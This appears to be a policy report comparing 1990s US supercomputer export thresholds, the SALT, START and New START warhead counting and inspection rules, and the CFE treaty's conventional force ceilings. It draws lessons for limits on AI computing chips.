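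In 1992 the United States required an export licence for any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

### Four tiers of countries

BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, created the tiers in January 1996. It assigned each country to a tier based on the country's record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States and the risk of diversion.

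| Tier | Examples in 1996 | Fastest computer without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, the Gulf states | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost nothing |

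The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) explains the reasoning behind the limits. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on sale around the world within two years, and judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses. The civilian limit for Tier 3 thus reflected what the bureau thought it could control more than what it thought was dangerous.

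### Notice before shipment, checks after it

The 1996 rule also made exporters responsible for screening their buyers. A company could ship a 7,000-MTOPS machine to China without a licence if it judged the buyer to be civilian, but it had to keep a record of the sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1998) reported that BIS issued 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. It also found that the government was getting incomplete information on the unlicensed exports.

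The screening soon failed. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. China returned the Sun computer in November 1997. Russia refused to return the IBM computers but agreed, after two years of talks, to move them to a new commercial centre in the same town.

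In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had about ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. After shipment, the exporter had to report the buyer's name and address and each machine's serial number. The Commerce Department had to verify each export after delivery. The president could raise the threshold, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months, a period Congress later cut to 60 days.

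GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that by September 1999 companies had given notice of 938 proposed exports to buyers they believed were civilian. The Commerce Department could not keep up with the checks. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, who was in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them on computers that were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

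China allowed no checks until 1998, when it agreed to terms for visits. Garcia testified that China was still refusing access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. The Clinton administration had argued that no country would accept visits without notice, and that visiting every site regardless of the buyer wasted effort. The backlog supports the second argument, because Congress had based the inspection requirement on a computing speed that ordinary machines soon reached, so inspectors had to spend time checking harmless computers.

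The government reduced the task mainly by raising the speed threshold. From March 2001 the same speed triggered both the notice and licence requirements, so companies no longer had to report unlicensed machines after shipment. The Commerce Department approved 22 licences for Tier 3 countries in fiscal year 2001, according to its chapter on *High Performance Computers* (2002) in a report on export controls. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

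### Ordinary processors catch up

BIS kept the 1996 limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised the civilian limit for Tier 3 by a factor of 27 between August 1999 and March 2002. The table shows each change in MTOPS.

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Machines of 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
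| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | Machines of up to 6,500 were too common to control |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 by October | Continuing technical progress |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Machines of up to 28,000 were widely available |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link small computers together |
| March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 | Faster computers were widely available |

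The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable". Officials had based the limits for military buyers on the belief that an eight-processor computer was harder to obtain or assemble than a four-processor one. The bureau dropped that distinction in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) because good processors, boards and operating systems were by then on sale everywhere.

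Officials based the 28,000-MTOPS limit on manufacturers' production plans. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn and an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001. Officials set the limit just above the speed of that computer. By March 2002, a rule in the Federal Register (2002) let civilian buyers in China and Russia import single processors of up to 12,000 MTOPS without a licence. Six years earlier, exporting a whole computer that fast would have required a licence even for South Korea.

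The Commerce Department defended this practice, arguing that a limit works only if it sits just above what a buyer could get from a non-American source, because a lower limit costs American companies sales without denying the buyer anything. But Congress had also told the president to assess every significant military use of the newly permitted machines, and GAO found that he had not. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's August 2000 report covered 22. The Defense Department replied that it had meant to give examples, since almost any computer had some military use. That is true of the technology, but it also suggests that officials no longer had a security reason for choosing one speed over another.

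Some engineers wanted the limits to adjust automatically to the market. One proposal was to index them to a published list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Another, from an analysis by Sandia National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, was to let companies export a model freely once they had sold perhaps 100 or 500 units in the United States. A government official objected that sales have nothing to do with national security. BIS took up a similar idea in January 2026, when it tied the number of H200 chips that China could receive to American purchases.

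### Linking small machines

Buyers could also get round the limit by joining many permitted computers into a cluster. By 1999, engineers had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, two and a half times the limit set for Tier 3 the following year. One Indian research centre already had such a cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, another nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO agreed and called the control system ineffective in the title of its report.

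A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Livermore estimated that the best commercial clusters performed up to a third as well as the best large machines. Clusters also took more work to run, though GAO noted that India and China had plenty of skilled, inexpensive labour. A limit on single machines could still have mattered for problems that can't be divided into parts for separate computers to solve at the same time. The president acknowledged in his August 2000 report that such problems existed but didn't identify them.

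In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration gave clustering as a reason for the new limit of 85,000 MTOPS (*Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). President Clinton kept the controls only because the 1997 law required them, and he asked his successor to seek their repeal.

GAO listed other remedies. One was to control networking equipment, but companies in many countries already made it. Another was to attach monitors to exported computers, but officials doubted that a monitor could show what a computer was used for, and thought that an unsupervised customer could tamper with the monitor.

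### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed the new measure, and the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their export controls, had adopted it the previous December. The formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations a second on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Tier 3 countries needed a licence for anything above 0.75 WT.

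*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) describes two errors that the change corrected. Cheap processors had gained circuits for sound and video that work on short numbers, and by counting those operations CTP overstated the processors' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, which run closer to their peak speed on many scientific problems. BIS called the weight of 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines compared with vector machines.

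APP did not solve the problem of clusters. BIS added up all the processors in a machine with a specially designed network, but if ordinary networking equipment connected the servers, it counted only the fastest server. The BIS guide gives the figures for the machines below.

| Computer | Peak 64-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | APP (WT) | Licence for Tier 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, 1,024 vector processors | 18.4 | 16.6 | Yes |
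| Cray XT3, 4,096 AMD processors | 21.3 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 1,024 servers on Ethernet, 4,096 of the same AMD processors | 21.3 | 0.006 | No |

The XT3 has a better network and would be faster than the Ethernet cluster on problems in which processors exchange results constantly. But its rating is 1,024 times the cluster's, whereas Livermore had estimated a factor of three in 2000. BIS's reason was that Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and a licence requirement for ordinary servers would have burdened exporters without stopping anyone from building more clusters. In November 2026 BIS took the opposite approach for rented AI chips and counted linked data centres together.

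A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is. This made sense for computers used to simulate explosions, but it would be useless for counting AI chips, whose owners mostly want speed on numbers with fewer bits. The new limit also soon needed revision, and Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

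### Limits per machine and national totals

These controls set no limit on a country's total computing power. In late 2000, for example, an Indian buyer could import a hundred civilian computers of 28,000 MTOPS each, or 2.8 million MTOPS in all, without a licence. The controls therefore provide no evidence on whether a government would respect a national limit, or how officials could count the machines a country already owned.

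A limit on a country's total computing power would remove the advantage of buying small machines and linking them, because each machine would count toward the total wherever its owner put it. This works only if officials count small machines, and the 2025 country allocations left out small orders and slower chips.

The threshold of 4,800 TPP for AI chips could become outdated, as the limits of the 1990s did. If chips for ordinary computers reach it, BIS will have to start controlling mass-market products or raise the threshold. Pressure from foreign suppliers is weaker now because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, whereas in 2000 companies in many countries could sell the parts for a cluster.

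## Nuclear weapon limits from SALT to New START

From 1972 until February 2026, with some gaps, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) accepted limits on the long-range nuclear weapons each could keep ready to use. These agreements capped national totals, whereas the computer controls of the 1990s capped the speed of single machines. Each government had to check for itself whether the other was complying.

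The earliest agreements relied largely on satellites, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Satellite photographs show missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. That mattered little while each missile carried one warhead. In the 1970s both countries began fitting missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets, so counting launchers no longer gave much idea of the number of warheads. Negotiators needed counting rules that turned what a satellite could see into an agreed number.

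### SALT II: counting by type

In June 1979 the two countries signed the SALT II treaty, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it. It limited each country to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 could be launchers of land-based missiles.

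If either country had ever tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the lower limits, whatever was inside it. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles sat in similar silos, so the parties agreed to count all the silos there as multiple-warhead launchers.

SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile at the most that type had carried in a test. The cap was ten for the Soviet RS-20 and seven for the American Minuteman III, though the United States had never deployed a Minuteman III with more than three and promised not to. Each release manoeuvre in a test counted as a warhead, whether or not one came off, because a country might otherwise have practised releasing ten warheads while dropping only six.

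Aircraft needed a similar rule, because the Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same model as one of its bombers. To keep them from being counted as bombers, the Soviet Union agreed to give the tankers visible, function-related differences that showed they could not do a bomber's job.

SALT II still did not limit the total number of warheads. A force of 820 Minuteman IIIs, with three warheads each, and a force of 820 Soviet RS-18s, with six each, would both have counted as 820, although the first would have carried 2,460 warheads and the second 4,920.

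The treaty put some limits on improving missiles. Each country could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

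### START I: attributed warheads

In July 1991 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which limited warheads directly. The text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* limits each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers after seven years, with higher limits after three and five years.

The parties agreed on a number of warheads to attribute to each existing type of missile. Every deployed missile of that type added that number to the total, even if it carried fewer. No missile was allowed to carry more, so an inspector only had to confirm that a missile held no more than its attributed number.

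A country could have abused this system by testing a large new missile with one warhead and adding more later. For most new types, the negotiators therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight that a missile can send towards its targets. The attributed number had to be at least 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that missile, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a 300-kilogram warhead would give

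0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 = 5.3

and would count as at least five warheads, even if its owner had only ever tested it with one.

A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 in total. If it took more than two warheads off a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, which made the change hard to reverse. It also could not keep missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers at the same land base, where inspectors might confuse them.

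START I counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight and could carry up to 16. A bomber equipped only with nuclear bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The usual justification was that bombers take hours to reach their targets and face air defences, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The rule gave both countries a reason to put warheads on bombers instead of missiles. For example, the United States could put 3,000 cruise missiles on 150 bombers and use only 1,500 of the 6,000 warheads it was allowed.

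### New START: warheads actually on missiles

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. They had seven years to reach the limits in the *New START Treaty*:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers.
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.
- 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and heavy bombers.

The limit of 800 covered empty silos and bombers under repair, so neither country could hold a large reserve of launchers to fill quickly.

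For missiles, the parties stopped using attributed warhead numbers and counted the warheads actually on board. Each deployed bomber still counted as one warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that this rule could err in either direction. Bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so counting one warhead per bomber overstates what is aboard on an ordinary day. But the figure is far too low if the weapons stored at bomber bases should count.

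Critics objected to the second point. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty would not necessarily reduce deployed warheads. The governments had advertised a cut of about a third, but that was measured from the top of the 1,700 to 2,200 range agreed in 2002. Measured from the bottom, the cut was less than 9%, and a country could make up the difference with weapons for its bombers. The arithmetic is right, but the loophole was limited because each country could deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers combined.

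The table applies both treaties to an invented force of 700 missiles and bombers, loosely modelled on the American one.

| Part of the force | Warheads it carries | Count under START I | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, of a type attributed with three | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 240 submarine missiles with four warheads each, of a type attributed with eight | 960 | 1,920 | 960 |
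| 40 bombers equipped for 20 nuclear cruise missiles each | up to 800 | 400 | 40 |
| 20 bombers equipped for 16 nuclear bombs each | up to 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | up to 2,480 | 3,540 | 1,420 |

The same weapons count as 3,540 warheads under START I and 1,420 under New START, and neither figure is the number the force could deliver. The fall in the headline limit from 6,000 to 1,550 therefore overstates the cut in weapons, because part of it came from the new counting rule.

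If the country put two more warheads on each land-based missile, its New START total would rise by 800 to 2,220, far over the limit. Its START I total would not change, because START I counted the warheads a force could carry, while New START counted those its missiles were carrying at the time. The New START rule was more accurate but harder to check, and it let each country keep warheads in storage that it could put back on its missiles later.

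### How the two sides checked

Verification began with a shared database. Twice a year, each country declared its total number of deployed warheads, the numbers on land-based and on submarine missiles, and the number at each base open to inspection. In the March 2012 exchange, the United States declared 1,737 warheads and Russia 1,492, according to the US State Department. Russia was therefore already under the 1,550 limit, almost six years before the deadline. The United States declared 1,040 launchers and bombers and Russia 881, so both had to make cuts to meet the limit of 800.

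Either country could publish the totals, but both had to agree before either could publish the coordinates of the sites, their diagrams or the serial numbers of individual weapons. Each country therefore knew much about the other's weapons that the public did not. Any government worried about publishing the locations of its data centres could ask for similar terms.

Negotiators had to decide when a weapon started and stopped counting. A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, and a silo when its door was first installed and closed. Some types of missile travel in a sealed tube called a launch canister. Once a missile had been put in its canister, the canister counted as holding a missile until the missile was launched or removed, so inspectors did not have to open every canister.

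Between the exchanges, each country had to notify the other of changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair. The countries sent 43 types of notification through dedicated communication centres in the two capitals, and more than 2,300 notifications in a little over a year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, so each side could use the notifications to follow individual weapons. START I had required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers, which are the hardest to count from above. Some proposals would give AI chips similar identifiers.

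On-site inspections tested the declarations. Each country could make 18 a year. Up to ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites with only non-deployed weapons, or of sites that had formerly held weapons. A Type One inspection of a missile base went as follows:

1. The inspectors gave little more than a day's notice that they were coming, and named the base only after they had landed.
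2. The host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads by eye.

Checking one missile per visit can reveal widespread cheating if inspections are repeated. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, one random inspection would have a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten in a year would have a 65% chance, and thirty over three years would have a 96% chance. A country that overloaded only two or three missiles would probably escape detection, but it would gain almost nothing.

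Inspectors could go only to declared or formerly declared sites, so each country still relied on satellites to find secret missile bases. Both START treaties banned interference with the other side's satellites and other monitoring equipment. They also banned concealment that would impede this monitoring, except for ordinary shelters at missile bases. Under START I, each country could also ask the other up to seven times a year to display some of its weapons. The host then had 12 hours to move mobile launchers out of their garages, or bombers out of their hangars, and leave them in the open for satellites to photograph.

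The negotiators of New START dropped these displays, START I's permanent monitoring of missile factories, and its inspections of places suspected of secretly assembling mobile missiles. According to a US State Department (2010) fact sheet, they wanted a simpler and cheaper system that drew on 15 years of experience with START I.

Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear arms, including those of both START treaties, have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though any undiscovered violations would be missing from this record. Baker also points out that the strongest systems all followed weaker ones. The Soviet Union and the United States allowed inspections of medium-range missile sites under a 1987 treaty before they allowed inspections of their long-range weapons. This gives some reason to doubt that governments would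 accept intrusive checks on AI chips in a first agreement.

### Inspections and disputes

American inspectors arrived in Russia for the first New START inspection in April 2011. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year. By the State Department's count, the two countries made 328 inspections before the visits stopped in 2020, almost exactly their combined quota for nine years.

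The longest dispute concerned weapons that the United States had converted so that they would no longer count. To get below the limit of 800, it disabled 56 missile tubes on submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained that it couldn't confirm that the changes were permanent. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile in an afternoon, but it is much harder to prove that nobody could restore a tube or a bomber. A limit on installed chips would have the same problem if governments could meet it by disabling chips instead of destroying them.

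The two sides also had to consider weapons that the treaty did not list, such as the nuclear-powered torpedoes and cruise missiles that Russia was developing. Either country could raise a "new kind" of weapon in a joint commission that was to meet at least twice a year, but could not force the other to count it.

In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19 and never restarted them. The US State Department found that since 2022 Russia had failed to meet its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the commission.

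### Three years of limits without inspections

On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and stopped sending data and notifications. President Putin's conditions for resuming included an end to American support for Ukraine and British and French participation in arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but Russia did not use that clause and said it would respect the three numerical limits.

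The United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March 2023 and most notifications starting in June. It also stopped admitting Russian inspectors. It continued to warn Russia of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required, according to the US State Department (2023).

This left a ceiling in force with no agreed means of checking it. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what American officials could still tell by their own means. They had high confidence that Russia had engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But they thought it had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in its last update, in September 2022, so loading one more submarine would have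 taken it over the limit.

The department could not certify that Russia was complying, though it judged that the violations did not threaten American security. It also conceded that inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number. Satellites and spies were thus enough to rule out a militarily significant build-up, but not to confirm compliance with a precise ceiling when the other side was a warhead or two below it. Negotiators who expect to lose their inspectors would do well to leave some room below the limit.

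### Expiry and the position in December 2026

The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. But in January he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires," and said the United States would get a better agreement, according to a fact sheet by NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear threats.

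New START expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake agreement between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The talks did not take place. At the end of the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

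Russia has said that it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Neither country now has to tell the other how many warheads it has deployed. The United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads by one 2025 estimate from outside the government. Outside estimates usually include weapons at bomber bases, which the treaty counted as one per aircraft, so this figure doesn't show a breach. But without a shared counting rule, the two countries could disagree about what staying within the limits means.

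Either country could quickly expand its deployed force by loading stored warheads onto missiles it already has. The force in the example above could go from 1,360 warheads on its missiles to 3,120 without any new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started a race to load more warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

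The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. However, Trump told Fox News that when China was asked to stop building weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000.

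China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Those totals include weapons in storage, which New START did not count. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China expand its arsenal greatly, while a ceiling in proportion to present stocks would make its inferiority permanent. Japanese officers made the same complaint about the 60% ratio that the Washington treaty set for Japan. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a dispute over equal or proportional ceilings because their forces were already roughly equal when they began to count.

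## Conventional force ceilings in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990 to stop either alliance from massing forces for a surprise attack. The nuclear treaties split their totals between two countries, but the CFE had to divide its ceilings among countries as different as the Soviet Union, which had about 20,700 tanks in the area, and Iceland, which had none.

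### Group limits and national shares

Both alliances accepted the same limits. The table lists them alongside what each alliance declared in November 1990. The limits come from the treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online.

| Category | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country | NATO's holdings | Warsaw Pact's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
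| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

To get down to 20,000 tanks each, the Warsaw Pact had to give up 13,191 and NATO 5,091. NATO was already under the aircraft limit and could have bought more.

The negotiators wanted no country to hold more than about a third of all the weapons in the area. A third of both alliances' tanks is two thirds of one alliance's, so the Soviet Union could still hold most of its group's allowance. For aircraft the share was 38%. The American and Soviet foreign ministers had settled on an aircraft limit that met the Soviet high command's minimum needs, according to FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter of an official American history.

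Each alliance then divided its limits among its members. In a binding agreement two weeks before the signing, the Warsaw Pact limited the Soviet Union to 13,150 tanks, Poland to 1,730 and Hungary to 835. NATO allocated only 19,142 of the 20,000 tanks it was allowed, with the largest shares going to Germany, at 4,166, and the United States, at 4,006 (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991, *Verification of the CFE Treaty*). Every country told all the others its share and was solely responsible for staying within it. Inspectors could therefore compare each army with a number that its own government had announced.

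### Transfers of shares and weapons

A country could raise its share by giving 90 days' notice. If the increase would take its group over a limit, another member of the group had to lower its own share first or at the same time. Countries could not trade shares with the other group. Scrapping tanks made room for another member only if the country that scrapped them also lowered its share. A group's shares therefore had to add up to no more than its limit, even when its actual holdings were much lower.

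NATO members also passed weapons to one another. Countries with too many modern tanks planned to give them to allies, which would destroy older ones instead. Turkey, for example, arranged to accept 1,050 tanks from the United States and Germany. This reduced the number of tanks in Europe but raised their average quality. The treaty did not limit production or replacement, and it counted the newest tank the same as one from the 1950s, a weakness shared by Qatar's chip quota.

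### Regional sub-limits

Europe-wide limits alone would still have let an alliance gather its forces at the border. The negotiators therefore set a limit for each of a series of nested areas around Germany, and a separate limit for the northern and southern flanks. The figures below are for each alliance and cover weapons in active units.

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
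| Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| The same, plus Denmark, France, Italy, Britain and the western Soviet districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| The same, plus Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flanks: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
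| Whole treaty area | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

An alliance that didn't fill its limit in the innermost area could use the remainder in the next area out, but it could not use an outer area's remainder further in. Aircraft and helicopters had no regional limits because they can cross Europe too quickly for such limits to matter.

Each alliance could keep another 3,500 tanks in fenced storage sites with no more than three gates each. Owners had to give 42 days' notice before removing anything, apart from a few items out for repair. Stored tanks counted towards the 20,000 limit, but the notice period gave the other alliance several weeks' warning before those tanks could join an attack.

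### Deciding what counted as a tank

A tracked armoured vehicle counted as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. The weight excluded fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, as the naval treaties had excluded a warship's fuel. A lighter vehicle with a gun of that size counted as an armoured combat vehicle if it weighed at least 6 tonnes. Troop carriers also counted as armoured combat vehicles, with or without a cannon. Because the carriers varied so much, the negotiators capped the more heavily armed kinds at 18,000 within the limit of 30,000 armoured combat vehicles.

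The parties also listed more than 240 types of weapon by name, so inspectors rarely had to decide from general definitions whether a weapon counted. Some vehicles shared a chassis with a troop carrier but could not carry an infantry squad, and these "look-alikes" did not count. The Soviet MT-LB carrier qualified as a look-alike if workers removed the seats on the left side and welded in an ammunition rack at six or more points.

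Aircraft were harder to agree on. NATO wanted to count any plane that could deliver weapons. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count planes by mission and leave out interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. NATO feared that this would let an alliance hide aircraft legally, since an air force can change a plane's mission with an order. The final definition mostly followed NATO's approach, but a separate declaration let each alliance keep 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the limit. BIS faced the same choice between capability and use over recommender systems in November 2026, and it chose use.

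Exempt weapons included those still being manufactured, held in museums, awaiting export, or crossing the area within seven days.

### Weapons moved out of scope

In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks west of the Urals. When it signed the treaty, it declared 20,694. It had scrapped or exported some of the others, but it had also sent thousands to Asia, where the treaty didn't apply. This was legal because the treaty was not yet in force. According to FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons of all kinds there. It would have had to give up 28,430 tanks to reach its share from its 1988 force, but only 7,544 from the force it declared.

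American officials at first suspected the Soviet Union of hiding 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. According to the official history that FAS hosts, the Soviet foreign minister had listed the transfers in a letter a month before the signing, and in January 1991 American intelligence cut the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000.

The Soviet high command had also assigned 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces to naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and argued that naval equipment did not count towards the treaty's limits. It made the same argument about roughly 1,700 troop carriers that belonged to its nuclear missile forces. All 21 other signatories rejected this interpretation, and President Bush held the treaty back from the US Senate.

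The Soviet government settled the dispute with a binding statement at a conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the official American commentary, explains that neither side had to give up its interpretation. The naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to cut an equal number elsewhere, half of them inside the treaty area. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, which the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up. The missile forces kept their carriers, up to a fixed number that did not count towards the Soviet share.

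The Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The pledge was only politically binding and allowed no inspections, so other governments had to monitor compliance by satellite. Russia, which inherited the promise, had met about a third of it by the deadline and blamed the shortfall on cost. In 1996 the parties gave Russia until 2000 and agreed to accept tanks left outdoors with their hatches open as evidence of disposal.

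The main lesson for a compute ceiling is that negotiations give parties time to avoid the limit. The Soviet Union had almost two years of talks in which to move its weapons. Buyers who expect a limit on chips could similarly stockpile them before it starts, or ship hardware to a country the limit doesn't cover.

### Data exchanges and inspection quotas

Each year every country told the others which units it had, where they were and how many weapons of each type they held. The first exchange took place in a Vienna palace the day before the signing. According to FAS, delegates put their data books on long tables and walked round collecting everyone else's.

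The number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many inspectable units it declared, chiefly regiments, air bases and storage sites. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* sets the quota at 20% of these units in the treaty's first 120 days, 10% a year during the three years of cuts, 20% in the 120 days after the cuts and 15% a year from then on. Countries could also ask to search undeclared areas of up to 65 square kilometres, though the host could refuse.

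During the talks, NATO wanted to base inspection quotas on a country's area and number of weapons. The Warsaw Pact preferred to use the number of units, and its approach prevailed. Under this approach, units with no limited weapons dropped out of the count. The Soviet ambassador had told other delegations to expect 1,600 inspectable units, but by February 1991 his government declared only 910. This lowered its quota for the first 120 days from 320 inspections to 182. A country that could choose how to group its data centres into sites could likewise lower a quota based on the number of sites.

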